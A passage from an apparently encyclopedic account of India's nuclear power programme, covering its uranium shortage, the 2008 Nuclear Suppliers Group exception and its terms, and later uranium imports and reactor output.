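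The shortage grew out of an earlier surplus. Until the early 1990s reactors opened late and ran badly, so uranium concentrate piled up. Government auditors criticised the cost of holding it, and in 2008 the department told later auditors that the criticism had contributed to the closing of new mining projects. Denial therefore contributed indirectly to the shortage, because it had helped to delay the reactors that would have used the uranium. Cuts in public spending during the 1990s also held back mining, according to Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009).

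Then the reactors improved and needed much more fuel. A new source of uranium takes 10 to 15 years to go from first exploration to production. In August 2000 a committee of the department warned of a shortage from 2003–04, and in June 2001 a second committee predicted that it would come sooner. The department still obtained approval for four more reactors, at a cost of ₹63.5 billion, without telling the cabinet plainly that they would lack fuel. The state mining company's plan covered only 46 per cent of what the reactors would need between 2001 and 2008.

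The auditors found that some of the delays were well within the department's control:

- The only working mill, at Jaduguda, could process about a quarter less ore than the mines could produce. The company began to enlarge it only in September 2006.
- An opencast mine at Banduhurang was ready in October 2006 but had nowhere to send its ore. The mill meant for it was due that March and was still not in commercial production in December 2008.
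- Geologists finished exploring the Domiasiat deposit in Meghalaya in 1992. The company applied for a mining lease nine years later and took twelve years to write the project report.

By March 2007, 93,472 tonnes of ore were waiting to be milled. At two tonnes of ore per kilogram of uranium, this held only about 47 tonnes of uranium, roughly a year's fuel for one 220-megawatt reactor. The unopened mines mattered more than this backlog. The department blamed the delay at Domiasiat on local opposition and the state government. Opponents have kept the deposit closed ever since, so an earlier application might have failed too, but the company could have learned this in the 1990s and turned to other sites sooner.

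*India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (Curtis 2007), a report for an American national laboratory, estimated that the heavy-water reactors needed 455 tonnes of uranium a year. India could produce at most 430 tonnes, including 200 as a by-product of other industries. The Indian auditors found that sources other than uranium mines had produced nothing by March 2008. That left at most 230 tonnes a year, about half of what the reactors needed, which is close to the load factor they achieved.

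A shortage on this scale required both denial and slow mining. With access to the world market, India would have bought the missing fuel. In 2009, after the exception, it received 300 tonnes of uranium from France and 60 tonnes from Russia, according to a minister's reply to parliament (Lok Sabha, *Shortage of Fuel for Atomic Plants*, 2009). Together, these shipments equalled about four-fifths of Curtis's estimate of India's annual need.

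But the NSG rule that blocked uranium imports dated from 1992, so the department knew it could not count on foreign uranium. It had prepared for the same problem with heavy water by keeping a strategic stock. In November 1999 the Atomic Energy Commission had called for stocks of both heavy water and nuclear fuel. The department told the auditors that the two materials were not comparable, because heavy-water production was less certain. This is unconvincing, since opening a uranium mine in India was at least as uncertain. Kakodkar, then head of the department, came close to conceding the point in 2007, when he said that the mismatch would not have arisen if India had pursued its mining projects in the spirit of Bhabha's first one at Jaduguda.

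The department had a better defence for building reactors it could not fully fuel. It argued that a country that cannot buy reactors abroad has to keep its own engineers and manufacturers in work or lose them. The policy later brought some benefit. Rajasthan 5 and 6 joined the grid in December 2009 and March 2010, soon after the first imported uranium arrived. If India had waited for the fuel before starting construction, they would have opened years later.

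Even with imports, the reactors could not have returned to full output immediately, because the fuel plant at Hyderabad could then make only 600 tonnes a year, less than they would have needed to run at 85 per cent of capacity.

### Denial, management or money?

When the parliamentary committee asked in 2001 why nuclear power had grown so slowly, the department answered that it had needed to develop its own designs and manufacturing methods, had done so under international export controls, and had run short of money in the 1990s. Kakodkar also blames denial for considerable delay. The evidence that denial slowed India down is strongest for the years between 1974 and about 1990, when Indian factories were making many components for the first time and India was short of heavy water for the Madras reactors.

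Ramana argues in his 2006 paper that the department used the sanctions to present every routine step as a heroic success and to blame every failure on foreigners. He points out that Indian engineers still bought some components abroad, hired a few foreign consultants and attended international conferences. He thinks the deeper problem was a lack of outside scrutiny. The Atomic Energy Commission answers directly to the prime minister, and the safety regulator reported to the commission whose projects it was supposed to check. The auditors made a related criticism in 2008, that one person headed both the department and the commission and so supervised himself.

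There is good evidence that the 1984 plan was poorly managed. The department ordered equipment for ten reactors before starting construction on any of them, and ₹10.7 billion worth of it lay unused, some in conditions that were damaging it. By March 1998 the government had spent ₹52.9 billion on the plan and generated no electricity from it, according to an earlier audit reported in Business Line's *Atomic Energy 'Profile' flayed* (1999). Frontline thought the auditors had blamed the wrong people. Critical parts took three or four years to arrive, so ordering early made sense if the government funded the reactors it had promised, but it didn't fund them.

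The government approved much less money than the nuclear programme sought. For the 1985–90 plan, it approved ₹20.1 billion of the ₹38.1 billion the programme needed, according to People's Democracy, the weekly of an Indian communist party. For 1992–97, the department proposed ₹151 billion and the government approved ₹42.6 billion, of which only ₹7.6 billion was to come from the budget. The Nuclear Power Corporation had to find the rest, and it borrowed at interest rates of 12 to 17 per cent. The 1992–97 plan figures come from the Lok Sabha's *Power Production* (1999), in which the minister responsible attributed the missed target entirely to lack of money and did not mention denial.

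Ramana disagrees because the department's budgets were nearly always high, though he accepts that the early 1990s were an exception. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, offers a way to reconcile the two views: governments paid generously for the department's laboratories and staff but hesitated to pay for large numbers of reactors. Tellis finds "much truth" in the claim that denial caused delays, but he also blames land costs, public protest, and building reactors one or two at a time, which kept suppliers from producing parts cheaply. Another cause he cites is faults that engineers discovered during or after construction. At Kaiga, for example, part of the concrete dome over a reactor collapsed in 1994.

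Lack of money is the most convincing explanation for the 1990s, because India had never started most of the reactors that were missing in 2000. The government approved the two larger reactors at Tarapur in January 1991, but work began only in 1998, after it approved a new budget. Export controls could not have caused that wait. But they may have made the lack of money worse, because reactor exporters often lend buyers much of the price, as the United States did at Tarapur and Russia did at Kudankulam. India had to pay for the reactors it built itself from taxes and domestic borrowing.

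Before 2003, India had enough uranium for the few reactors it was running, so poor ore and local opposition mattered much less. They became important after that, but only because India could not import uranium.

### Three comparisons

India's projects were behind schedule before the test. Rajasthan 1 took nine years with Canadian designs, equipment and engineers, and in May 1974 Madras 1 was still unfinished more than six years after its approval. If Rajasthan 2 and the two Madras reactors had also taken nine years each, India would have had six power reactors by the middle of 1980, with about 1,300 megawatts, instead of three with about 600. On this estimate, denial halved India's capacity in 1980, but without it the country would still have reached only a sixth of Bhabha's target.

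This estimate is rough. It overstates the effect of denial by attributing every delay beyond nine years to it. It also leaves out any reactors that India might have bought abroad, or built sooner if the early ones had gone well, which understates the effect.

South Korea, which had open supply, expanded nuclear power faster than India. It opened its first power reactor in 1978, nine years after Tarapur, but by the end of 2000 it had 16 reactors with a capacity of about 13,700 megawatts, five times India's. One of them, Wolsong 1, was a heavy-water reactor from Canada that opened in 1983 after five and a half years of construction. India's Madras 1, a reactor of the same family but a third of the size, opened nine months later, sixteen years after its approval.

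South Korea had joined the NPT in 1975 and could buy reactors, fuel and training. But other differences from India also favoured nuclear power there. South Korea had little coal, and its electricity company could afford to order large reactors one after another. India had plenty of coal, and by 2000 its state electricity boards owed the Nuclear Power Corporation more than ₹10 billion in unpaid bills. The comparison makes it likely that open supply would have helped India a good deal, but not that India would have matched South Korea.

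India's record after 2008 counts against denial as the main cause of its slow nuclear growth. In 2024, sixteen years after trade reopened, India had only 7,425 megawatts of nuclear capacity, by Tellis's count. Gupta and Ramana (2019), in *A Decade After the Nuclear Deal*, concluded that the promised growth had not materialised. If suppliers had been the only obstacle, capacity should have grown much faster once they returned. But this does not prove that denial had done little harm earlier, because large reactors take many years to plan and build, and a 2010 Indian liability law discouraged foreign companies from selling them.

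Imported fuel had a much quicker effect. Rajasthan 2 ran at full capacity on foreign uranium after its repairs, while reactors that depended on Indian uranium were still running below capacity several years later, according to the Department of Atomic Energy. Ending denial solved the fuel problem for reactors that could use imports, but it did not make India much better at building new reactors.

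### Did denial meet its security aim?

The suppliers had cut India off to keep it from making more nuclear explosives, but in May 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Kakodkar, who took part in the 1974 and 1998 tests, says India was responding to its worsening security and to the world making the NPT permanent. He says the draft Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear explosions, finally prompted India to test before such a ban could prevent it. He was defending a decision he had helped carry out, but the timing fits his account.

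Political choice explains the 24 years between the tests better than denial does. In 1974 CIRUS and the Trombay plutonium plant could already supply a weapons programme without further foreign help, and Dhruva added a larger source of plutonium in 1985.

The tests also helped the department that the cut-off had been meant to restrain. In *The Power of Promise*, Ramana calls them a "godsend" for the department, because critics had been attacking it for missing its forecasts. Its annual budget rose from ₹18.4 billion in 1997–98 to ₹55 billion in 2006–07, more than doubling after inflation.

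Meanwhile, a growing share of the programme lay outside international inspection. In May 1974 all three of India's working power reactors were under safeguards. By May 2007 only four of its 17 were. India had built reprocessing plants, an enrichment plant and the Dhruva reactor outside safeguards. If the NSG had kept allowing sales to inspected plants after 1992, India might have bought some reactors under safeguards instead of building its own outside them. Eight power reactors were still outside safeguards in 2026, according to the Indian defence research centre CAPSS (2026).

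India would probably have kept some plants closed to inspectors whatever the suppliers did. In 1956, Bhabha told a conference on the IAEA's statute that countries could accept safeguards on projects built with foreign help and still "run their own parallel programs", using what they had learned from the inspected projects. India later did roughly this, which is the best argument for denial, because more trade would have brought more inspected reactors but also more expertise for the uninspected plants.

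Denial may also have limited how many weapons India could make. Bombs and power stations drew on the same small supply of Indian uranium, so the government had to trade plutonium against electricity. Curtis noted that the weapons programme made the shortage worse. Power stations fell to half capacity, which shows that much of the shortage fell on electricity generation. India does not publish how it divided the uranium, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also made fewer weapons.

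The suppliers also hoped to discourage other countries from following India. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all accepted full-scope safeguards in the 1990s, partly to gain access to nuclear trade. Each also had other strong reasons, including the end of military rule in Argentina and Brazil and of apartheid in South Africa, so it is hard to know how much India's treatment influenced them. That treatment did not deter Pakistan, which cared far more about India's bomb than about access to reactors. Pakistan carried out its own nuclear tests in May 1998, shortly after India's.

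## Why was India given an exception in 2008, and on what terms?

The United States proposed the exception, mainly because it wanted a stronger India on China's border. India wanted uranium and an end to the supplier cut-off. In return it agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, while keeping its weapons. The negotiations took more than three years and nearly failed twice, first in the Indian parliament and then at the Nuclear Suppliers Group in Vienna. The governments reached agreement partly by leaving open what would happen if India tested another bomb.

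### What each side wanted

Tellis (2023), in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement*, gives the fullest account of the American motive. He helped negotiate the deal as a State Department adviser, so he knows the subject well but is also defending his own work. He says President George W. Bush's administration decided that India's nuclear weapons did not threaten the United States and would help India stand up to China without relying on American support. The administration therefore stopped treating the weapons as a reason to refuse trade.

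In public, both governments talked about energy. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, begins with India's need for affordable energy and the rising price of oil. Tellis was also writing 18 years after the first agreement, when rivalry with China dominated American policy, which may have influenced his account. But the terms support his account of the weapons, because the United States did not require India to stop producing plutonium for bombs. It probably would have required this if its main aim had been to limit the arsenal.

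American companies hoped to sell reactors to India. On 10 September 2008, the day Bush sent the final agreement to Congress, India's foreign secretary wrote that India intended to buy American reactors with a total capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts, more than twice that of all its existing nuclear plants. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for American lawmakers, notes that he made this conditional on acceptable prices and terms. France and Russia also had commercial reasons to support the exception. According to Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, France had reached an agreement with India in late 2007 to build six reactors, and Russia had reached one to build four.

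Supporters of the deal could cite India's non-proliferation record as an exporter. India had not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology to other countries, and in 2005 it passed a law tightening its export controls. Its external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called the record "impeccable". Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigned against the deal, replied that India had a history of building weapons in breach of its promises of peaceful use (Kimball 2008). Governments deciding whether to sell to India had more reason to care about how it had used its imports, which was Kimball's point, than about its record as an exporter.

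India most urgently needed fuel, since its heavy-water reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium. It also wanted access to reactors, dual-use equipment and technology. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the NSG's decision as the end of "the technology denial regime" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

### The joint statement, the separation plan and the Hyde Act

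Bush and Singh announced the bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. Bush would seek changes to American law and to the NSG's rules. According to an Indian fact sheet, Outlook India's *Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, India would separate its civil and military nuclear plants, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol, and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. An Additional Protocol normally gives IAEA inspectors more information and access, to help them find undeclared nuclear work.

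In written answers to Senator Richard Lugar, *Lugar India Responses*, the Bush administration acknowledged that the moratorium and India's policy of not exporting enrichment or reprocessing technology were already in place. India's main new concession was to separate its civil and military plants, but the two governments had not yet agreed on a timetable.

Bush and Singh agreed on a separation plan in March 2006, when Bush visited India. In a statement to parliament, which Outlook India published as *No capping of our strategic programme*, Singh said India would offer 14 thermal reactors for safeguards. This left out India's fast breeders, which have no moderator and so are not thermal reactors.

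American law was a further obstacle. Since 1978, the Atomic Energy Act had required full-scope safeguards for both cooperation agreements and export licences. It also required the United States to stop nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device after 10 March 1978. India still counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state and had tested in 1998.

Congress dealt with this in the Henry J. Hyde Act. The House passed its version by 359 votes to 68 in July 2006, and the Senate passed its own by 85 to 12 in November. Bush signed the final act on 18 December. Singh expected the remaining negotiations to be difficult, according to Boese's *Congress Exempts India From Nuclear Trade Rules*.

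The Hyde Act let the president waive the old requirements for India once he had certified seven things:

- India had provided a credible separation plan.
- The IAEA's board had approved a safeguards agreement.
- India and the IAEA were making substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol.
- India was actively supporting a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons.
- India was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.
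- India had brought its export controls into line with those of the NSG and of a similar group for missile technology.
- The NSG had agreed by consensus to make an exception for India.

The last condition let any single NSG member block American nuclear trade with India. The act also barred most American exports for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production. The Senate had wanted to make the waiver depend on India's help in containing Iran's nuclear programme, but the final act only required the president to report on that help.

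Many of the deal's American critics accepted trade with India but wanted stricter conditions. The most influential, Howard Berman, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In August 2008 he warned Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that an NSG waiver with fewer conditions than the Hyde Act would put American companies at a severe disadvantage, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Foreign competitors could then have sold India things that American companies could not.

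### The bilateral agreement and the revolt in New Delhi

In July 2007 the two governments agreed on the text of a treaty, often called the 123 agreement after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs such treaties. India next had to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA, but Singh's coalition depended on the votes of four communist and other left-wing parties. These parties threatened to bring down the government because they thought the deal would tie India to the United States. The main opposition party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), also opposed the deal and promised to renegotiate it if the party returned to power.

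Singh could conclude a treaty without parliament's approval, but he needed a majority to stay in office. In November 2007 the left-wing parties supporting his government let him open talks with the IAEA on the understanding that a joint committee would see the resulting draft before it went to the agency's board. The government never showed it to the committee. On 9 July 2008 the IAEA sent the draft to its board at India's request, and the left-wing parties withdrew their support the same day. Singh narrowly won a vote of confidence on 22 July.

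The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August, although Pakistan and some other members had expressed strong reservations. India then needed the NSG's approval.

### Three days in Vienna

The NSG had 45 members and still decided by consensus, as France had insisted in 1975. In March 2006 the United States had circulated a draft waiver that allowed a member to sell to India only if that member was satisfied that India was still meeting all its commitments. By August 2008, after talks with New Delhi, the Americans had replaced this condition with a general duty to consult. A meeting on 21 and 22 August ended without agreement.

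The members met again on 4 September. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted the waiver to end trade if India conducted another nuclear test and to prohibit sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India rejected both demands and insisted on a "clean" exemption.

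Srivastava counted seven countries still holding out at the end of the first day. On 5 September Mukherjee released a statement to reassure them (Mukherjee 2008, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*). He said India remained committed to its voluntary moratorium on testing and would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology for others. He also repeated that India would sign an Additional Protocol and work for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

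The Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in the statement. A day earlier, a spokesman for Singh's Congress Party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if the national interest required it. The chief American negotiator, John Rood, nevertheless said the statement gave the talks the reassurance and momentum they needed. The hold-outs could also cite the statement in the waiver and argue that India had made a promise on which the waiver depended, while India could say it had only repeated its own policy.

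The talks continued until 2.30 the next morning. Srivastava says that Switzerland and New Zealand then accepted a revised text, leaving only Austria and Ireland opposed. The Arms Control Association, however, lists New Zealand among the last to give way. By then the main dispute was whether the waiver should automatically end nuclear supply if India conducted a nuclear test.

China's part in this is less certain. Srivastava, writing two days after the meeting, says that the Chinese delegation did not attend the final day. He also relays reports that China had encouraged the last hold-outs and that Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao. Kimball lists China among the governments that issued statements after the decision, but it could have done so without attending. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records only that the members adopted the waiver by consensus. An absent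 government does not block a consensus, so staying away would have let China avoid both endorsing the waiver and being blamed for stopping it.

Rice telephoned foreign governments throughout the meeting. Afterwards, one diplomat told Reuters that many delegations had "felt pressured to some extent into a decision by the Americans". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming the six objectors. Neither account identifies a particular threat or offer, but the diplomat's description is credible because several governments accepted a text that lacked what they had demanded.

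The consensus rule gave every member a veto, but some could use it much more easily than others. The suppliers had needed France's cooperation in 1975, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand neither sold reactors nor ran nuclear power stations. As other objectors dropped out, the few that remained risked being blamed alone for blocking an exception that the United States, France, Russia and Britain supported.

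The NSG adopted the waiver on 6 September. The diplomat said members received the decision in complete silence. Rice later said most people had not expected the NSG to agree that weekend (*India, U.S. Plan Push on Atomic Agreement in Congress*).

Governments immediately interpreted the decision differently. New Zealand declared that the exemption would become "null and void" if India conducted a nuclear test. Japan had agreed on condition that India's testing moratorium continued, according to *NPT at a crossroads* (The Japan Times, 2008). But India's external affairs minister told Indians that they had a "clean waiver" (Mukherjee, 2008, *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*).

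### Approval in Washington

The Bush administration now urged Congress to act quickly, since other countries could soon start selling to India. Bush submitted the bilateral agreement on 10 September and certified that India had filed a declaration of its civil plants with the IAEA. Eight days later an IAEA spokesperson said that India had "not yet" done so.

Both statements had some basis. India had sent the IAEA its separation plan on 25 July, and the State Department argued that this met the Hyde Act's requirement, though not the safeguards agreement's. Congress avoided the dispute by requiring India's eventual declaration to be broadly consistent with the plan.

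Congress also waived a 30-day waiting period. Berman agreed to a quick vote after Rice promised that the United States would make it a "highest priority" to get the NSG to ban enrichment and reprocessing exports to countries outside the NPT. The House approved the agreement on 27 September by 298 to 117.

In the Senate, Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment stating that the United States would end nuclear trade if India tested again. The bill's supporters called the amendment unnecessary because American law already required this, and the Senate rejected it. The Senate passed the bill on 1 October by 86 votes to 13. Bush signed it a week later, and the agreement took effect on 6 December 2008.

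### What India opened to inspectors

The table sets out the exception as a whole, including later steps that completed it.

| Subject | What India gave | What India received | What remained ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 | Foreign fuel and equipment for those reactors | Whether India could respond to a fuel cut-off by limiting safeguards |
| New reactors | Safeguards on any it imported or declared civil | The right to import reactors and to classify Indian-built ones itself | How many Indian-built reactors would be civil |
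| Fuel | Safeguards on imported fuel and the plutonium made from it | Access to the world market and American support for a fuel reserve | The size of the reserve, and the meaning of "corrective measures" |
| Nuclear tests | A restatement of its voluntary moratorium | No automatic cut-off in the waiver | Whether all suppliers would stop after a test |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | A restatement of its policy not to spread them | American consent to reprocess, with conditions | Whether any supplier might sell it the technology |
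| Export rules | Adherence to the NSG's guidelines | Consultation on changes, but no vote | What would happen if India disagreed with a change |
| Weapons programme | Support for a future treaty ending production of fissile material | A promise that cooperation would not affect its military plants | When it would stop producing material for weapons |

The 22 reactors included several that India was still building. Six of the 22, two each at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam, were already due to be under safeguards because foreign suppliers had provided or helped build them. The plan added eight more, all Indian-built PHWRs, at Rajasthan, Narora and Kakrapar. India left out the two Madras reactors, the four at Kaiga and the two larger PHWRs at Tarapur.

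The plan also left out India's two fast breeder reactors, its enrichment plants, the Dhruva research reactor and nearly all its reprocessing. It excluded civil plants on sites with military importance, even if the plants did no military work. One such site was Kalpakkam, which had the two breeders and a prototype submarine reactor. India therefore remained free to use the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor to make plutonium for weapons.

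The Congressional Research Service questioned whether this was really a separation, because reactors on the military side would still supply electricity to the public. But inspectors would have a clear boundary to check, since each reactor was either on India's list or not.

India decided which of its nuclear plants to place under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets it offer plants "on the basis of its sole determination". In July 2008 Anil Kakodkar, then chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said India would class a plant as civil only if it benefited from foreign cooperation. The annex listing the plants was still blank when the IAEA published the agreement in May 2009. India submitted its first list, of 14 facilities, that October. It left out six reactors that it had promised to add by 2014.

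Srivastava expected India to build all its future power reactors on the civil side, eventually putting about 90 per cent of its facilities under safeguards. Neither the plan nor the safeguards agreement required this. The only firm rule was that foreign supplies had to go to safeguarded plants.

Once India has listed a plant, safeguards on it end only when India and the IAEA jointly decide that the plant is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The safeguards also cover plutonium made in the plant and any fissile material later made with that plutonium. India thus accepted, for its civil programme, the kind of control that Bhabha had opposed in the 1950s.

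India's Additional Protocol added little. The IAEA's board approved it in March 2009 and India signed it that May, but it omitted most of the standard provisions and required India only to report its nuclear exports. The standard version helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activities, but looking for them would have made little sense in a country that openly kept military plants closed to inspectors.

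### What India could do if the fuel stopped

India had lost its American fuel supply at Tarapur, so it asked for much stronger assurances this time. In the bilateral agreement (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007), the United States supported a fuel reserve large enough to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would bring together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

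American law included an almost opposite policy, that if the United States ended nuclear exports to India under its own laws, it would try to stop other countries from supplying India as well. Congress also wanted any fuel reserve to match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", so that India could not stockpile enough fuel to ignore a cut-off.

The two policies are compatible only if they apply to different situations. The administration told Congress in January 2008 that it did not intend the fuel assurances to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. On that reading, the United States would help after a commercial or political interruption but not after a test. The administration had asked Congress to keep this answer private, but Berman released it on 2 September, two days before the Vienna meeting. Singh's opponents then accused him of misleading the country about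 the assurances.

India also secured wording in the preamble to the safeguards agreement that it "may take corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. India did not define these measures, and Kakodkar described them as "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics feared that India might take reactors or fuel out of safeguards.

The main text gives India no such right. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said that the main text's specific rules on ending safeguards override the general language of the preamble. This is the better reading, because India accepted detailed conditions for ending safeguards and a fuel shortage is not one of them. India could still buy fuel elsewhere, use its reserve or put Indian uranium into the reactors, without removing anything from inspection.

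The bilateral agreement supports India's argument somewhat more. Its binding Article 5.6 links India's acceptance of permanent safeguards to the fuel assurances and to corrective measures. The relevant part remains in force even if the agreement ends. The State Department maintained that corrective measures could not weaken safeguards on American supplies, but India could claim that the suppliers had broken the bargain first, much as it had threatened to do when the United States considered ending supplies to Tarapur.

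### What suppliers could do if India tested

The bilateral agreement does not mention nuclear tests. Either government can end it with a year's notice and, if consultations fail, stop cooperating sooner. Before either step, both governments must consider whether the action that prompted it was a response to "a changed security environment" or to similar actions by other states. This wording would fit an Indian test that followed one by China or Pakistan.

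The United States could also demand the return of what it had supplied, but it would first have to consult India about keeping the reactors running, and it would have to pay the market value and the cost of removal. American law was stricter than the agreement. It required exports to stop after a nuclear test unless the president decided otherwise and Congress let that decision stand.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) waiver had no equivalent provision. Paragraph 2 of the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's commitments, including the moratorium. Paragraph 3 makes them the basis for the waiver, "without prejudice to national positions thereon", so each government could keep its own view of whether the commitments were conditions.

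If any member thinks that circumstances require consultation, the members must meet and act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, the existing rule on responding to a buyer's nuclear explosion. Kimball considered the link to India's testing moratorium undeniable and expected suppliers to end trade at once if India tested. Most might well do so, but a joint cut-off would need consensus, so any one member could block it.

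The consensus rule that had made the exception hard to get also made it hard to withdraw. Individual governments could still stop their own sales, but others could replace them, as France had done at Tarapur. In an agreement the two countries initialled in December 2009, Russia gave India a stronger promise than the American one, to keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

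The objectors in Vienna wanted a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the waiver only kept the NSG's existing call for restraint. Ireland did announce, however, that after consulting the others it understood that no member intended to make such sales. The objectors also expected the group to adopt a general rule soon excluding countries outside the NPT, which made an India-specific ban seem less necessary. The NSG agreed on such a rule in June 2011.

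The bilateral agreement allowed these transfers only if the two governments amended it first, and the Hyde Act barred most of them anyway. American companies therefore could not sell India an enrichment plant under the deal, although both governments called it "full" nuclear cooperation.

India got American consent to reprocess used fuel, which it had long sought for the fuel at Tarapur. To reprocess new American fuel, it had to build a special reprocessing plant under safeguards and use the separated plutonium only in safeguarded plants. The two governments' *Arrangements and Procedures*, signed in July 2010, set the detailed rules for two such plants. India had not built either by June 2012.

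### Between a nuclear-weapon state and an ordinary NPT member

The Japan Times called the agreement "virtual recognition" of India as a nuclear-weapon state. India gained something close to this in practice, because it could buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons, but its legal status did not change. The bilateral agreement describes both countries as states with "advanced nuclear technology", which avoids the question of India's status.

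| | Recognised nuclear-weapon state | India after the exception | Ordinary NPT member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The NPT allows it to keep them | Keeps them outside the NPT | Has promised not to acquire them |
| Safeguards | On civil plants it offers voluntarily | On plants it lists and on imports, with no unilateral exit | On all its nuclear material |
| Nuclear imports under NSG rules | Not subject to the full-scope condition | Only for civil plants under safeguards | Available if it has full-scope safeguards |
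| Duty to negotiate disarmament | Yes, under the NPT | Only its own stated policy | Yes, under the NPT |

India's position is closer to that of a nuclear-weapon state, since both choose which domestic plants to open to IAEA inspection. But India's choices are harder to reverse. The United States, for example, can withdraw a plant from its voluntary list, whereas India can remove one only if the IAEA agrees that the plant is no longer usable.

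Ordinary NPT members accept far more inspection than India, and Kimball objected that India got similar access to trade in return for political promises. India's moratorium and its support for disarmament are political promises, but the safeguards on its listed plants are legally binding. Those safeguards do not depend on membership of any treaty, so in one respect they are more durable than an ordinary member's full-scope agreement, which normally lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT.

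## What did India gain from the exception?

India soon got the fuel it needed, but the right to import reactors has so far brought it very little. By March 2017 it had bought roughly 9,000 tonnes of foreign uranium, and fuel shortages no longer held back its power stations. At the start of December 2026, no reactor that India had bought since the exception was producing electricity, and the only ones under construction were Russian.

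### Uranium contracts and imports

Suppliers began signing contracts within three months of the NSG waiver. The table lists the main ones, and its entries up to 2015 come from the World Nuclear Association. Areva was a French nuclear company. TVEL makes fuel for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, and Kazatomprom is Kazakhstan's national uranium producer.

| Supplier | Agreed | Quantity | Delivery period |
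|---|---|---|---|
| Areva, France | December 2008 | 300 tonnes | 2009 |
| TVEL, Russia | February 2009 | 2,000 tonnes of natural-uranium pellets for PHWRs, and 58 tonnes of enriched pellets for Tarapur | Ten years for the natural uranium |
| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | April 2011 | 2,100 tonnes | To 2014 |
| Navoi, Uzbekistan | August 2014 | 2,000 tonnes of concentrate | To 2018 |
| Cameco, Canada | April 2015 | 3,200 tonnes of concentrate | To 2020 |
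| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | 2015 | 5,000 tonnes | Four years |
| Cameco, Canada | March 2026 | Nearly 22 million pounds of concentrate, or about 10,000 tonnes | 2027 to 2035 |
| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |

Deliveries were uneven. The next table lists tonnes of material, mostly oxide pellets from Russia and concentrate from other suppliers, so it slightly overstates the amount of uranium. The periods in the first two rows may overlap by a few months.

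| Period | Russia | Kazakhstan | Canada | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2014 | 2,058 | 2,100 | 0 | 300 | 4,458 |
| 2014–15 | 297 | 283 | 0 | 0 | 580 |
| 2015–16 | 346 | 0 | 251 | 0 | 597 |
| 2016–17 | 187 | 1,924 | 1,234 | 0 | 3,345 |

No Uzbek uranium appears in these figures, although the contract with Navoi had been running since 2014.

India imported enough uranium in 2016–17 to last about eight years in the PHWRs that could take foreign fuel. Not counting the long-closed Rajasthan 1, there were nine of these, with a combined capacity of 1,960 megawatts. At about 40 tonnes a year for each 220 megawatts, they would have needed some 360 tonnes a year. They needed less in 2016–17 because two of them, at Kakrapar, were shut for repairs throughout. India was probably building up the fuel reserve that the United States had agreed to support in 2007.

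### The recovery in output

The Association put the average load factor of India's power reactors at only 40 per cent in 2008. In July 2017 it described the 14 reactors on imported uranium as running at rated capacity, and the eight on Indian uranium as close to it. This cannot be literally true, because the two older Kakrapar reactors were still out of service and Rajasthan 1 had not run since 2004. But it suggests that the reactors able to run had enough fuel.

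India's nuclear plants ran at a load factor of 74 per cent in 2023, generating 47.9 billion kilowatt-hours from about 7,380 megawatts of capacity. That figure includes the two old Tarapur reactors, which were idle for refurbishment all year, so the rest did slightly better. In 2007–08 the heavy-water reactors ran at only 50 per cent.

The eight reactors outside safeguards gained indirectly. They cannot use foreign uranium, but they no longer had to share the output of Indian mines with the other reactors. This also left more Indian uranium available for weapons. The benefit took time to reach the eight, and one of them, Kaiga 4, opened about 30 months late in January 2011 because of a uranium shortage. The safeguarded Rajasthan 5 had started up on Russian fuel in November 2009.

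### The 2026 fuel deals

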